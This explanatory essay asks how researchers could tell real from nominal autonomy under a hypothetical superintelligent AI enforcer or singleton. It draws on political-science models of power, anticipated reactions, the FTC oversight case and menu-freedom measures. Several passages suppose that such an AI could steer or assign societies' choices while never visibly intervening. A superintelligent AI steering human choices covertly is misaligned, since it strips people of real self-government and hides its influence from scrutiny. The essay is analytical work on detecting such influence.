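# How to tell real from nominal autonomy under a dominant authority

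## What the question asks

Autonomy is the ability of a person, a community or a state to form its own goals and act on them. A provincial assembly may have every legal right to set its own taxes and still vote, year after year, only for taxes that the capital will tolerate. Its autonomy is then nominal, because it exists in law but not in practice. Its autonomy is real when it decides for itself what it wants and does it. The two can be very hard to tell apart from outside, and the difficulty grows with the capital's power, because a capital that everyone obeys in advance has no reason to veto or punish anything.

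The limiting case is a superintelligent AI that acts as a backstop for the whole world. Suppose this enforcer has a stated mandate that lets it prevent only a few catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and leaves everything else to states, communities and people. They are formally free, but they know what the enforcer could do to them, and they may come to choose only what they expect it to accept. The question is how anyone could find out whether that had happened. No such enforcer exists, so the evidence has to come from past and present authorities, such as federal governments and great powers, and from models and experiments. How much of it applies to a superintelligence has to be judged case by case.

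### An enforcer that nobody notices

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave a very general description of such an authority. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. Even a moral code could qualify, if enough people followed it and favoured fellow followers that holdouts found it in their interest to join.

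An agency able to do all of this may in fact do very little. Bostrom pictures a superintelligent machine that would only guarantee security, or perform some other minimal task of government, and whose presence would be "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants". He warns against assuming that it would micromanage and expand its own powers as large human bureaucracies tend to, though he grants that some singletons would. A mandate therefore limits an agency that is strong enough to ignore it, and the people living under that agency have to guess whether it will.

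Bostrom adds that such a machine might use evolutionary algorithms and other means to increase the diversity inside its domain, if diversity served its goals. He mentions this to show that a singleton need not look much like a government ministry. The possibility also makes freedom harder to measure, because most people would first look for variety among societies, and this authority could produce that variety itself. Sameness isn't reliable evidence of control either. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that forms by convergence, when all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and this need not involve anyone submitting to anyone else.

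Bostrom sees attractions in a good singleton. It could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space and keep one state or clique from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a world of many states, competitors may overtake a badly run state, neighbours may invade it, its people may leave, and the example of happier places may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Without other states, researchers would also have nothing to compare it with. They could not count on seeing what people do after it ends either, because Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton perpetually stable.

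### Influence without intervention

Political scientists have studied a milder version of this situation for decades. In *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, Fritz Scharpf (1993) observed that modern societies coordinate more than community, market and hierarchy can plausibly explain. He argued that many negotiations take place inside an existing hierarchical organisation or network of cooperative relationships, which widens the scope for agreements that increase total welfare and restrains the parties from pushing costs onto others. The phrase "shadow of hierarchy", which Norio Kazama traces to Scharpf's publications of 1993 and 1997, refers to the hierarchical part of this idea. An authority casts a shadow when its ability to intervene influences others' choices, even though it does not intervene.

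Tanja Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, explained that where one set of rules ranks above another, actors at the upper level may change the rules for those below and correct or replace the results. Those below know this, and it changes what they try to do in the first place. Her main case is the European Union, whose Court of Justice can settle a dispute against a member state although the Union has no force to make that state comply. National courts carry out the rulings, and the possibility of being overruled still affects domestic politics. An authority can therefore influence those below it with far less than overwhelming strength.

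The strength of the shadow of hierarchy depends on what people believe. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl define the shadow as legislative threats or inducements, and point out that firms decide whether to comply with a threat based on how likely legislators are to carry it out, and in what form. One of the studies they introduce deals with European paper and PVC manufacturers. The PVC firms regulated themselves because they faced the threat of a law, and the paper firms because they faced the threat of a stricter one. The threat was less credible because the European Commission's environment department preferred legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation. The Commission also made no threat about how the firms carried out their promises. The PVC scheme worked poorly as a result, but in the paper industry strong market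 incentives took the place of supervision.

A superintelligent enforcer might have no rival departments, and few people would doubt that it could carry out its threats, so we would expect nearly complete compliance on the matters its mandate lists. On other matters, the European evidence points in no fixed direction, because the enforcer's influence depends on whether people are confident that it will keep to the list. If they are, the probability of reprisal for a lawful but unwelcome choice is close to zero, and fear of the enforcer won't affect what they choose outside the mandate. Without that confidence, the same strength that makes the mandate effective will also influence their choices on matters it doesn't cover.

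In the same process, the weaker party adjusts its conduct in advance to what it expects the stronger party to do. The idea comes from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, whose *Man and His Government* (2023; first published in 1963) has a chapter on influence and the "rule of anticipated reactions". If a minister drops a bill before the president has heard of it because she expects him to veto it, a historian who only counts vetoes will miss the president's influence.

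Anticipation also happens between equals, so actors can depart a long way from their wishes without an authority forcing them to. This is a persistent source of error. Scharpf (2000), in *Notes Toward a Theory of Multilevel Governing in Europe*, calls it "mutual adjustment": governments make their own policies, but in response to one another's policies or in anticipation of them. His example is child labour in the United States early in the twentieth century. Even progressive state governments could not limit the employment of children, because they feared losing market share to states that did not. The pressure came from other states, though an outside observer might have suspected Washington. Washington eventually removed that pressure, after the constitutional changes of 1937 let the federal government set uniform rules.

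### Goals, and the power to act on them

Measuring substantive autonomy requires a more precise definition than "really free". In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon developed one for government agencies that adapts well. They were dissatisfied with formal models that equate an agency's autonomy with the size of its "zone of acceptance", the set of policies that its political masters will not or cannot overturn. They argue that these models describe discretion, the leeway an actor has within a given sphere, and leave out where the actor's aims come from.

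Under this definition, an autonomous agency must form its own goals and be able to act on them. It must arrive at those goals by its own process, without simply deriving them from outsiders' demands. Its members must also broadly share them, since a body whose factions want different things has no goals as a body. To act on its goals, the agency needs resources such as money, staff and legal authority, and a degree of safety from other people's power. Outsiders can limit an agency by preventing an action, by reversing it afterwards, or by letting it stand and punishing whoever took it.

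For regions, states and communities under an enforcer, the adapted definition of substantive autonomy is the ability to form one's own goals and act on them, in matters outside the mandate, without fitting them to the enforcer's wishes. A community can form its own goals without being able to act on them, as when a region wants a policy but does not dare adopt it. The reverse can also happen. A region that has learned to want only what the enforcer likes can act on every wish it has, and will sincerely report that nothing constrains it, even though its goals are not its own.

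The definition for agencies requires only that an agency arrived at its goals through a process that could have led somewhere else, even if it disagrees with no one. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of American bureaucracy whose work Caughey and colleagues build on, had required an autonomous agency's preferences to differ from those of politicians and organised interests. Caughey and colleagues reply that an agency which won the politicians over would then lose its autonomy by succeeding. Their definition seems right, and it matters a good deal for the enforcer, because regions that happen to like what the enforcer likes may be perfectly free. But "could have led somewhere else" is a claim about something that did not happen, and Caughey and colleagues concede that in practice autonomy may be observable only when there is a conflict.

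Another of their conditions gets harder to meet when the authority is an AI. They say an agency that depends totally on outsiders for its information cannot have autonomous preferences. They propose to test for this by, for instance, counting how many different sources the agency's reports cite and checking whether it can conduct its own investigations. A human government seldom controls everything its agencies can learn, but a superintelligent enforcer that also supplied the world's forecasts and expert advice might come close. A region could then deliberate freely and still end up indirectly adopting the enforcer's goals.

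They also separate formal autonomy, which the law specifies, from real autonomy. In Brazil, they note, the legislature set the share of the budget for each function of government, but the executive could release all, some or none of the money with almost no legal consequences. So an agency with an ample budget in law might still have had every reason to stay on good terms with the president. They treat real autonomy as a matter of degree, which is sensible for regions too.

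The question about the enforcer is in one respect narrower than the one Caughey and colleagues address. They would not call an agency highly autonomous if it had escaped the legislature only to fall under the control of an interest group. Here, only pressure from the enforcer matters, so a region that gives in to a rich neighbour has lost some autonomy, but that loss does not count against the enforcer.

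### What the mandate forbids and what people avoid

The arrangement restricts some freedom from the start. If the mandate bans engineered pathogens, a state that closes its pathogen programme gives up an option, but it does so openly, under a rule its citizens can read and argue about. People may think this restriction goes too far, but treating a stated restriction as evidence of secret domination would make every enforcer seem tyrannical.

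Actions that the mandate permits but people avoid are harder to measure. People may be unsure exactly where the mandate's limits are, and stay well within them to be safe. Or they may know the limits but expect the enforcer to make life difficult for anyone who displeases it, even when no limit is crossed. Clarifying the mandate's text would help only in the first case.

When a mandate lists what an enforcer may stop, looser wording gives people more to worry about. Vagueness affects agencies differently. Caughey and colleagues quote the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who holds that a bureaucracy has more autonomy when its mandates are fewer and more general. That is true of a mandate that tells an agency what to do, because a loose instruction leaves room for judgment.

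Three signs might distinguish substantive autonomy from nominal autonomy. The first is the range of options that actors propose, try out or campaign for. The second is displacement, the distance between what an actor chooses and what it would choose in a stated comparison case, called the baseline. The baseline might be a world with no enforcer or one whose enforcer keeps strictly to its mandate, and the choice between these changes the answer. The third is how much outcomes differ from one actor to the next. Range and outcomes are fairly easy to observe from a record of what people did and what came of it. Displacement is harder to measure because it requires knowledge of a world that may never have existed.

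### Five regions

An invented example shows how the signs of autonomy can conflict. Five regions each set one policy on a scale from 0 to 10, such as the share of land open to building or how far citizens may alter their own bodies. Left to themselves, the regions would choose 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The mandate forbids anything above 8.

In case A, the regions trust the enforcer to keep to its mandate. Four of them choose the policies they want, and the fifth, which wanted 9, stops at 8. In case B, they are unsure where the enforcer's limit is, so the two regions that wanted 7 and 9 choose 5 instead. In case C, they believe that the enforcer prefers middling policies and expect reprisals if they choose anything else. The top two regions again choose 5, and the region that wanted 1 moves up to 3. Case D has five other regions, which independently came to want 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 and choose those policies.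 In case E, the enforcer assigns the original regions the policies 7, 1, 8, 3 and 5, perhaps because it finds a varied world useful.

The range below is the highest policy minus the lowest. The mean displacement is the average distance between the policy each region wants and the one it gets. In case B, for example, the distances are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4, so the mean displacement is 1.2.

| Case | What happens | Policies wanted | Policies in force | Range | Mean displacement |
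|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Regions trust the mandate | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.2 |
| B | Regions are unsure of the line | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | Regions expect reprisals | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| D | Other regions want similar things | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | The enforcer assigns policies | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 7, 1, 8, 3, 5 | 7 | 3.8 |

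None of the five cases has to involve a visible intervention. In A, B and C no region crosses the line, so the enforcer has nothing to stop. In D it has no occasion to act. In E it could use advice and small inducements to bring about the assignment long before any vote, and each region would then enact its assigned policy by its own lawful procedure. A researcher who counted vetoes, reversals and punishments would score all five cases at zero. Caughey and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, make the same point about agencies: a perfectly obedient agent whom nobody punishes looks identical to a perfectly independent one. This is called observational equivalence, and researchers can use formal models to prove it for whole classes of cases.

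Ranking the cases by diversity puts A and E in a tie for first and D last. This is a bad answer, because everyone does exactly as they wish in D and nobody does in E. The policies in A and E are the same five numbers in a different order, so the variance, the number of distinct policies and any other statistic that ignores who holds which policy will be equal. Only E distinguishes the range of options that regions pursue from the spread of their outcomes, because its regions pursue nothing of their own and their outcomes still vary widely.

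Ranking the cases by displacement gives a much better order: D, A, B, C and then E. We can also subtract the displacement that the mandate openly requires. The 0.2 in case A comes entirely from the fifth region's move from 9 to 8, which the mandate required. Measured against an enforcer that keeps to its mandate, displacement falls to zero in A, 1.0 in B, 1.4 in C and 3.6 in E. The direction of movement also helps show why regions moved. Uncertainty about a line at 8 can explain why regions that wanted 7 and 9 pulled back, but not why a region that wanted 1 moved to 3. That move is the best evidence in the example that the regions in C were deferring to the enforcer's taste.

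All of this depends on the column of policies wanted, which the example stipulates. An outside observer of C and D would see two clusters of middling policies, and the regions in D, which are free, would look slightly more uniform. Asking the regions what they want may not help, because a region that gives up a policy for fear of reprisals has the same reason to hide that it wanted the policy. If the enforcer had spent a generation teaching the regions in D to want fours and fives, the figures in that row would not change.

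## Formal models of obedience without intervention

Political scientists ran into observational equivalence almost as soon as they tried to measure power. Herbert Simon's *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953) treats "A has power over B" as meaning that A's behaviour causes B's, and not the other way round. Ordinarily an observer could check this by looking for an order and then for compliance. But under Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, if B correctly guesses what A will want, B complies first and A never gives the order.

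Similar behaviour is also not enough to show that one actor influences another. March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, drew on Simon's work on causation and added this caution. His example was the premiers of Hungary and Romania, whose behaviour seemed to vary together. A reader in 1955 would have thought at once of Moscow, which influenced both.

Two years later Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned the idea into arithmetic. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all do as he says, because they would have done it anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power. Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

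M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

Here x is a response, such as the Senate voting for a tax increase, and w is something the powerful party does, such as a president appealing for the increase on television. If the chance of a yes vote is 0.4 with the appeal and 0.1 without it, M is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and the president has no power over the vote.

This formula is very hard to use when the enforcer is permanent. The enforcer may do nothing that an observer could count as w. If its mere presence counts as w, there are no data for the second probability, because nobody has seen how people behave without the enforcer.

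Jack Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl required a positive action by the powerful party and a demonstrable connection between the two parties. These requirements exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through control of information. In his 1975 book, *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, Nagel instead defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome. On this view, an enforcer that has never intervened in land policy still has power over it if a change in the enforcer's preferences would have changed the policy.

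The definition also explains why a region's agreement with the enforcer proves little about the enforcer's power. Brian Barry, quoted in *Power and luck* (2012), defined an individual's power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the individual desires. He called it luck when people get what they desire because it would have happened anyway. An enforcer that prefers moderate policies may just be lucky that its regions would choose them without its influence.

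### A model of tolerance

A simple model shows how an actor can obey completely without the enforcer ever intervening. The actor chooses a policy on a scale from 0 to 10. The enforcer, whose ideal policy is 4, sees the choice and either leaves it alone or replaces it with 4. The enforcer's loss from a policy equals the policy's distance from 4, and intervening adds a loss of c, so it replaces any policy further than c from 4 and tolerates the rest. The actor knows all of this before it chooses.

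Suppose the actor wants 9 and c is 3, so the enforcer tolerates anything from 1 to 7. If the actor chooses 9, the enforcer overturns it and the actor ends up with 4, five points from its ideal. If the actor chooses 7, the policy stands and is only two points from its ideal, so it chooses 7. If c is 1, it chooses 5, and if c is 0, it chooses 4. In general, the actor chooses the tolerated policy closest to its ideal, and the enforcer never overturns anything.

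The last of these results also assumes that being overruled leaves the actor worse off, for example through wasted effort or embarrassment. Otherwise, when c is 0, the actor gets 4 whatever it does, so it has no reason not to ask for 9 and let the enforcer overrule it. Even a slight loss from being overruled is enough to make the actor choose 4 from the start, which keeps the record empty.

Tolerance can shrink more slowly than the cost of intervening. If the enforcer's loss from a policy is the square of that policy's distance from 4, its tolerance is the square root of the cost. If the cost fell to a hundredth of its old level, tolerance would fall to a tenth. In both versions, tolerance reaches zero when the cost does.

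Like others in its family, the model equates an agency's autonomy with its "zone of acceptance", here the range from 4 − c to 4 + c. The rules of the game alone don't determine that range, because it also depends on what the enforcer wants and how strongly. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* argues that in any decision-making body where players act strategically, a player's power likewise depends both on the moves open to each player and on how the players value the outcomes. Caughey and colleagues complain that most models of this kind let the overseer only accept or veto. Real overseers can also delay, amend or punish.

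Punishment matters most when the actor is unsure how much the enforcer tolerates. Suppose the actor who wants 9 thinks that c is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Choosing 5 is safe and leaves it four points from its ideal. Choosing 7 leaves it two points away if c is 3 and five points away if c is 1, an average of 3.5, so it chooses 7. An observer will then see the enforcer intervene half the time. But if the enforcer also imposes a penalty worth more than one point, the actor chooses 5 and the enforcer never intervenes. An observer therefore sees less intervention from the harsher enforcer. Caughey and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a sufficient deterrent may never be used.

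Actors may also stop testing the limits as they grow used to them. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, start from the intuition that as power becomes stable, the powerful party threatens and penalizes less but gets more compliance from the same resources. They offer this as something a good theory should explain and do not claim to have measured it. They add that people can learn what to expect from a powerful party without dealing with it themselves, through reports, experience of similar parties or inherited tradition. A community might therefore stay well within limits that an earlier generation guessed at and nobody has tested since.

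### Changing what the enforcer wants

If power is causation by preferences, the natural test is to change the enforcer's preferences and see whether the actor's conduct changes. Suppose two actors both choose 5 when the enforcer's ideal is 4 and c is 1, so the enforcer tolerates policies from 3 to 5. One actor wants 9 and is holding back, while the other wants 5 and pays no attention to the enforcer. If the enforcer's ideal moves to 6, it tolerates policies from 5 to 7. The obedient actor then moves to 7 and the independent one stays at 5, without the enforcer intervening in either case.

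How far an actor moves depends on the tolerance. The table gives the choices of the actor who wants 9.

| Tolerance (c) | Choice when the enforcer's ideal is 4 | Choice when the enforcer's ideal is 6 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An actor that doesn't move may not be independent. If it wants 5, it would stay there during this shift even if it feared the enforcer, because the enforcer tolerates 5 both before and after. A bigger shift would reveal its fear. With the ideal at 7, the enforcer tolerates only policies from 6 to 8, and a fearful actor that wants 5 would move to 6.

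If a researcher could move the enforcer's ideal across the whole scale, conduct alone would reveal what each actor wants, provided c is above 0. With c at 1, an actor who wants 9 stays one point above the enforcer's ideal until that ideal reaches 8, then stays at 9 while the ideal moves from 8 to 10. The level at which the actor stops moving is the policy it wants, and the distance the enforcer's ideal travels while the actor stays there is twice the tolerance. The researcher could therefore infer the wanted policies that the five-region example had to stipulate. When c is 0, the method fails because the actor does exactly what the enforcer wants at every point, whatever its own wish.

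Actors must notice the change in what the enforcer wants, because they respond to what they believe it wants. An obedient actor would not respond to a secret change, but it could respond to a false rumour of one. The cause of the change must also not affect the actor's own preferences directly. Suppose new evidence about a disease persuades both the enforcer and a region to favour stricter rules. As in March's problem of the two premiers, their positions will move together although neither has influenced the other.

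The regions can also influence the enforcer. Dahl described a related problem in a study he had made with March and Nasatir, which ranked 34 US senators by how much more likely the Senate was to pass a measure when they voted for it than when they voted against it. A senator with no views of his own, whom Dahl called a chameleon, would rank highest if he always guessed correctly how the majority would vote and voted the same way. An enforcer that came to prefer whatever the regions were about to do would look just as powerful. Dahl's remedy was to observe what senators did before the vote, but he admitted that such observations were rarely available, even for a body as well documented as the Senate.

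### The Federal Trade Commission and its overseers

The economists Weingast and Moran applied the test to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair competition and deceptive trade, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982). The FTC had spent the 1970s pursuing oil companies, cereal makers, used-car dealers, undertakers, and advertisers who targeted children. In 1979 Congress held hostile hearings on the agency, and over the next two years it halted the FTC's most controversial work and curbed its powers. The common view was that Congress had finally caught an agency that was out of control.

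Scholars who thought regulatory agencies were independent pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings about them and barely looked at their budgets and appointments. Weingast and Moran replied that an obedient agency would produce the same evidence. Congress could reward agencies through their budgets, influence appointments before they were announced, and reserve investigations for agencies that defied it. The better this "club behind the door" worked, the less often Congress would have to use it. Weingast and Moran therefore looked for a prediction on which the two theories differed. Their *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) gives the formal version of the argument, a model of regulation that includes a legislature and predicts how an agency's decisions should change when the legislature's preferences do.

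They measured those preferences with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to members of Congress. The scores alone correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters, with high scorers favouring an activist commission. They measured the FTC's conduct by the share of its cases brought under each of several laws. If the FTC was obedient, then when the Senate subcommittee overseeing it was full of consumer activists, it should have brought more cases under new consumer laws and fewer under the laws that had kept it busy in the 1950s.

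Their estimates for 1964 to 1976 fitted this pattern. When the subcommittee's scores were higher, a larger share of the FTC's cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer credit law. A smaller share fell under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and under the old statutes on labelling fur, wool and textiles. The share of Truth-in-Lending cases also rose with the subcommittee chairman's score.

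The largest change in preferences came just after these years. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had sat on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score fell from 57 to 26 and its chairman's from 50 to 32, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran concluded that the FTC had served the old subcommittee faithfully and was punished for it by the new one, so it had not run away from Congress. The agency had many cases under way that it could not quickly drop, and its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been the Senate Commerce Committee's chief of staff under the old regime.

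This account fits the tolerance model well, since interventions should occur when an actor's beliefs about what its overseer will accept are out of date. But an independent agency would also have come into conflict with the new subcommittee, so the events of 1979 can't show which theory is right. The case for congressional control therefore rests on the estimates for the earlier years, which cover no shift as large and sudden as that of 1977 to 1979. Weingast and Moran used those estimates to predict that the shift would drastically reduce the share of Truth-in-Lending cases, but they did not observe the reduction.

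The political scientist Terry Moe attacked the study in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes on his article, he argued that Weingast and his colleagues assumed congressional control and illustrated how it might work, without showing that anyone should expect it. He also thought they had left out the president. The FTC had long provided patronage jobs and done very little. After a critical report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who removed the patronage appointees and made the agency activist, while many in Congress resisted. Moe also examined the statistics in detail and called the results spurious.

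Moe also doubted that Congress had effective means of controlling agencies. Changing a budget takes agreement among several committees and the full chamber, and cutting the funds of an agency that enforces a law too weakly would only weaken enforcement further. New legislation is hard to pass, so the threat of it is weak, and appointments are made by the president rather than Congress. Members of Congress also have little reason to correct an agency's drift unless voters care about the issue. This leaves agencies free to move within some limits, and Moe asked how wide those limits were. Weingast and Moran's test can show that an agency's conduct follows its overseer's preferences, but not how much deviation the overseer would have tolerated.

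Most of these doubts about weapons would not apply to a superintelligent enforcer, since it would not need to assemble a majority or wait for voters to take an interest. Moe's point about Nixon is harder to dismiss. Nixon was pushing the FTC in the same direction as the Senate subcommittee, and both the subcommittee and the agency may have been responding to the consumer movement that produced Nader's report. A single enforcer has no rival president, but the same events could change both its preferences and those of the regions it watches.

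I think Weingast and Moran found the right kind of evidence but not quite enough of it. They showed that a lack of hearings is not evidence of independence. That point is a matter of logic, and it survives Moe's critique. Their positive finding, that the subcommittee controlled the commission, is much less secure.

### Must an independent actor disagree?

Carpenter's rival definition of autonomy requires more than disagreement. In the wording that Caughey and colleagues quote, an agency is autonomous when it is politically differentiated and acts over a sustained period in line with its own wishes, and when elected authorities, organised interests and courts will not check or reverse it. The agency must have distinct preferences, the organisational capacity to devise policies and carry them out, and legitimacy, which means that a varied network of citizens and politicians believes in its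 abilities and supports its programmes.

The definition is appealing in practice, because an agency that regularly does what its overseers dislike and gets away with it can hardly be obeying them. But it gives strange results in the tolerance model. If the enforcer's ideal is 4 and c is 1, an actor can meet Carpenter's definition only if it wants something between 3 and 5 other than 4. An actor that settled on 4 after years of thought therefore can't be autonomous, although one that wants 4.5 may be.

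Caughey and colleagues avoid this result by requiring only that the actor's own process could have led to different goals. Carpenter's requirement is still useful for choosing evidence, because cases where the two parties want the same thing cannot show whether one would have given way to the other.

Carpenter's historical work also exposes a weakness in the preference-shift test. He found that agencies with good reputations and wide support could change what politicians wanted. If a legislature adopts an agency's view, their positions will converge just as if the agency had obeyed. Caughey and colleagues note that researchers who treat the politicians' change of mind as independent of the agency will miss the deepest kind of autonomy.

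The FTC's history shows signs that Congress and the agency influenced each other. Most of the rulemaking that drew criticism in 1979 had begun in Congress or followed congressional prodding, and Congress was still criticizing the agency for slowness in 1977. But the agency had already claimed the power to make general consumer rules, and a federal appeals court had agreed, before Congress confirmed that power in 1975. While in the Senate, Pertschuk had written much of the legislation he later administered at the FTC. By then people and ideas were moving between the two bodies, and it isn't obvious which was the principal. The turnover after the 1976 election is better evidence, since the FTC presumably did not arrange it.

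### Cheap intervention and fixed preferences

The tolerance model has two implications for a superintelligent enforcer, though nobody has observed either in a real authority of this kind.

Human overseers leave slack partly because intervening takes time and effort. Congress has other things to do, so an agency can drift some way before anyone corrects it. An enforcer that could watch everything and reverse anything with almost no effort would have a c close to zero, and the actor who wants 9 would end up at 4. Any slack would then have to come from limits on what the enforcer may act on. If it may overturn only policies above 8, as in the five-region example, and everyone knows it will respect that limit, its preference for 4 no longer affects the outcome. The actor who wants 9 chooses 8, and an actor who wants 7 chooses 7.

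An enforcer might also hold back because it valued restraint for its own sake. In the model, this would reduce the enforcer's utility from intervening and so restore some tolerance. But the amount of tolerance would depend on the enforcer's character and could change with it, whereas a binding limit works whatever the enforcer wants.

The larger the possible penalty, the more strongly people must believe in such limits before they follow their own wishes. Suppose an actor wants 7, which the mandate permits, but thinks there is a probability q that the enforcer will ignore the mandate, reset the policy to 4 and impose a penalty worth k points. Choosing 7 has an expected loss of q × (3 + k), while choosing 4 has a certain loss of 3. The actor therefore chooses 7 only if q is less than 3 / (3 + k). With no penalty, it will always take the chance. With a penalty of 27 points, a 10 percent chance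 of intervention is enough to deter it, and with a penalty of 297 points, a 1 percent chance is enough.

People would give up minor wishes first. An actor who wants 5 loses only one point by settling for 4, and with a penalty of 27 points, the actor settles once their doubt exceeds about 3.6 percent. A few bold departures from the enforcer's taste would therefore be poor evidence that people felt free in small matters. This assumes that the enforcer punishes small and large departures equally. If it punished small ones more lightly, the difference would shrink or disappear.

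The preference-shift test cannot be applied if the enforcer's preferences never change. Weingast and Moran could use it because elections changed the members and preferences of a Senate subcommittee. A superintelligence might keep the same goals for centuries, and its designers might have good reasons to ensure that it does. If the enforcer's ideal stays at 4 and c is 1, the obedient actor who wants 9 and the independent actor who wants 5 will both always choose 5, so a longer record would not distinguish them.

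Researchers would have to find some other source of variation. A change in the cost of intervening would work, if one occurred. When c rises from 1 to 3, the obedient actor moves from 5 to 7 and the independent one does not move. Differences in how much communities trust the mandate might also work. If the communities that trust it least also stay closest to what they think the enforcer likes, that would suggest obedience. This comparison is weaker evidence than a true shift, because communities that distrust the enforcer probably differ from the rest in many other ways. Removing the enforcer would be more informative, but that may never be possible under a stable singleton.

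## Philosophical accounts of open options and reserved power

In the tolerance model, an enforcer whose ideal is 4 and whose tolerance is 1 leaves an actor free to choose any policy from 3 to 5. Economists call this set of choices a menu, or an opportunity set, and since 1990 they have tried to rank menus by how much freedom each offers. A good ranking would help researchers interpret the first sign of autonomy, the range of options that actors pursue. Philosophers have debated whether people are free under an authority that leaves the whole menu open but could close it at any time.

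### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer. Foster (2010) restates and examines them in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*. Under anonymity, all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. Under strict monotonicity, a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Under independence, adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, doesn't change how they rank.

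Each condition is plausible by itself, but together they allow only one ranking. Take four options, a, b, c and d. By anonymity, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, so by independence {a, b} and {b, c} do too. {b} and {d} also offer equal freedom, so adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} do as well. Any two pairs, such as {a, b} and {c, d}, therefore offer equal freedom, whatever the options are. {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, so adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}. Since all pairs are equal, any menu of three offers more freedom than any menu of two. The same steps work for larger menus. Freedom then depends only on the number of options, a result that Pattanaik and Xu themselves called a "naive principle".

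Foster weakened the conditions to find which one made the ranking depend only on the number of options. If adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only other possible ranking treats all menus as equal. If removing an option shared by two menus may also change their ranking, the possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. All of these rankings still depend only on the number of options, so Foster attributes the result to anonymity. Anonymity ranks all one-option menus equally, which seems reasonable because none of them offers a choice. But combined with independence, it makes what the options are irrelevant in every larger menu too.

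An enforcer could score well on this measure while giving up little control. If it let a region set its land policy at 4.0, 4.1 and so on up to 4.9, the region would have ten options. A region that could choose only 1, 5 or 9 would have three and would count as less free.

### Diverse options and worthwhile ones

*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares a menu of ten ways to walk to work with a menu of one way to walk and one way to cycle. The shorter menu arguably offers more freedom because its options differ more.

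The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) gives a way to measure such differences. The method starts with one option and adds the others one at a time, scoring each by its distance from the nearest option already included. The diversity of the menu is the highest total that any order can produce. For the land policies 1, 5 and 9, the best order adds 9 to 1 for a score of 8 and then 5 for a score of 4, which makes 12. The ten policies from 4.0 to 4.9 score only 2.2.

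Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) proposes a different method, which gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weights of all the attributes that at least one option has. If walking and cycling each have a weight of 1 and each route has a weight of 0.05, ten walks on different routes score 1.5, while a walk and a bicycle ride on different routes score 2.1. Both methods fix the problem of near-duplicates, but somebody has to choose the distances or the weights. If a region's citizens care about who owns the land and the researcher measures only building density, the result will miss the differences that matter to the citizens.

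Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. Having many options that nobody would want adds little to anyone's freedom, even if those options are diverse. Fayard and colleagues accept this objection and don't count any option that is worse than another available one. For example, if someone can already walk to work, being able to hop there on one leg adds nothing to their freedom.

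Their method assumes a complete list of the dimensions of welfare that matter to the person, but in politics people disagree about that list. Suppose a village keeps a slow, costly way of farming because its ancestors farmed that way. If the list contains only income, health and safety, modern farming is better on all three, and an enforcer could abolish the old way without any measured loss of freedom.

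Foster describes a more cautious way to include value. A person may not know what she will want later, so one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might come to hold. This suits an enforcer that may last for centuries, since later generations may want things nobody wants now. But it often can't rank two menus. If a region might come to want either 9 or 4.5, neither the menu of 1, 5 and 9 nor the ten middling policies ranks above the other, because the first is better if the region wants 9 and the second is better if it wants 4.5.

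### Why people leave options unused

These rankings cover available options, but a historical record mostly shows which ones people pursued. A region that keeps its building limit at 5 when the mandate lets it raise the limit to 8 may prefer 5, lack the money for the roads that new building would need, or fear the enforcer.

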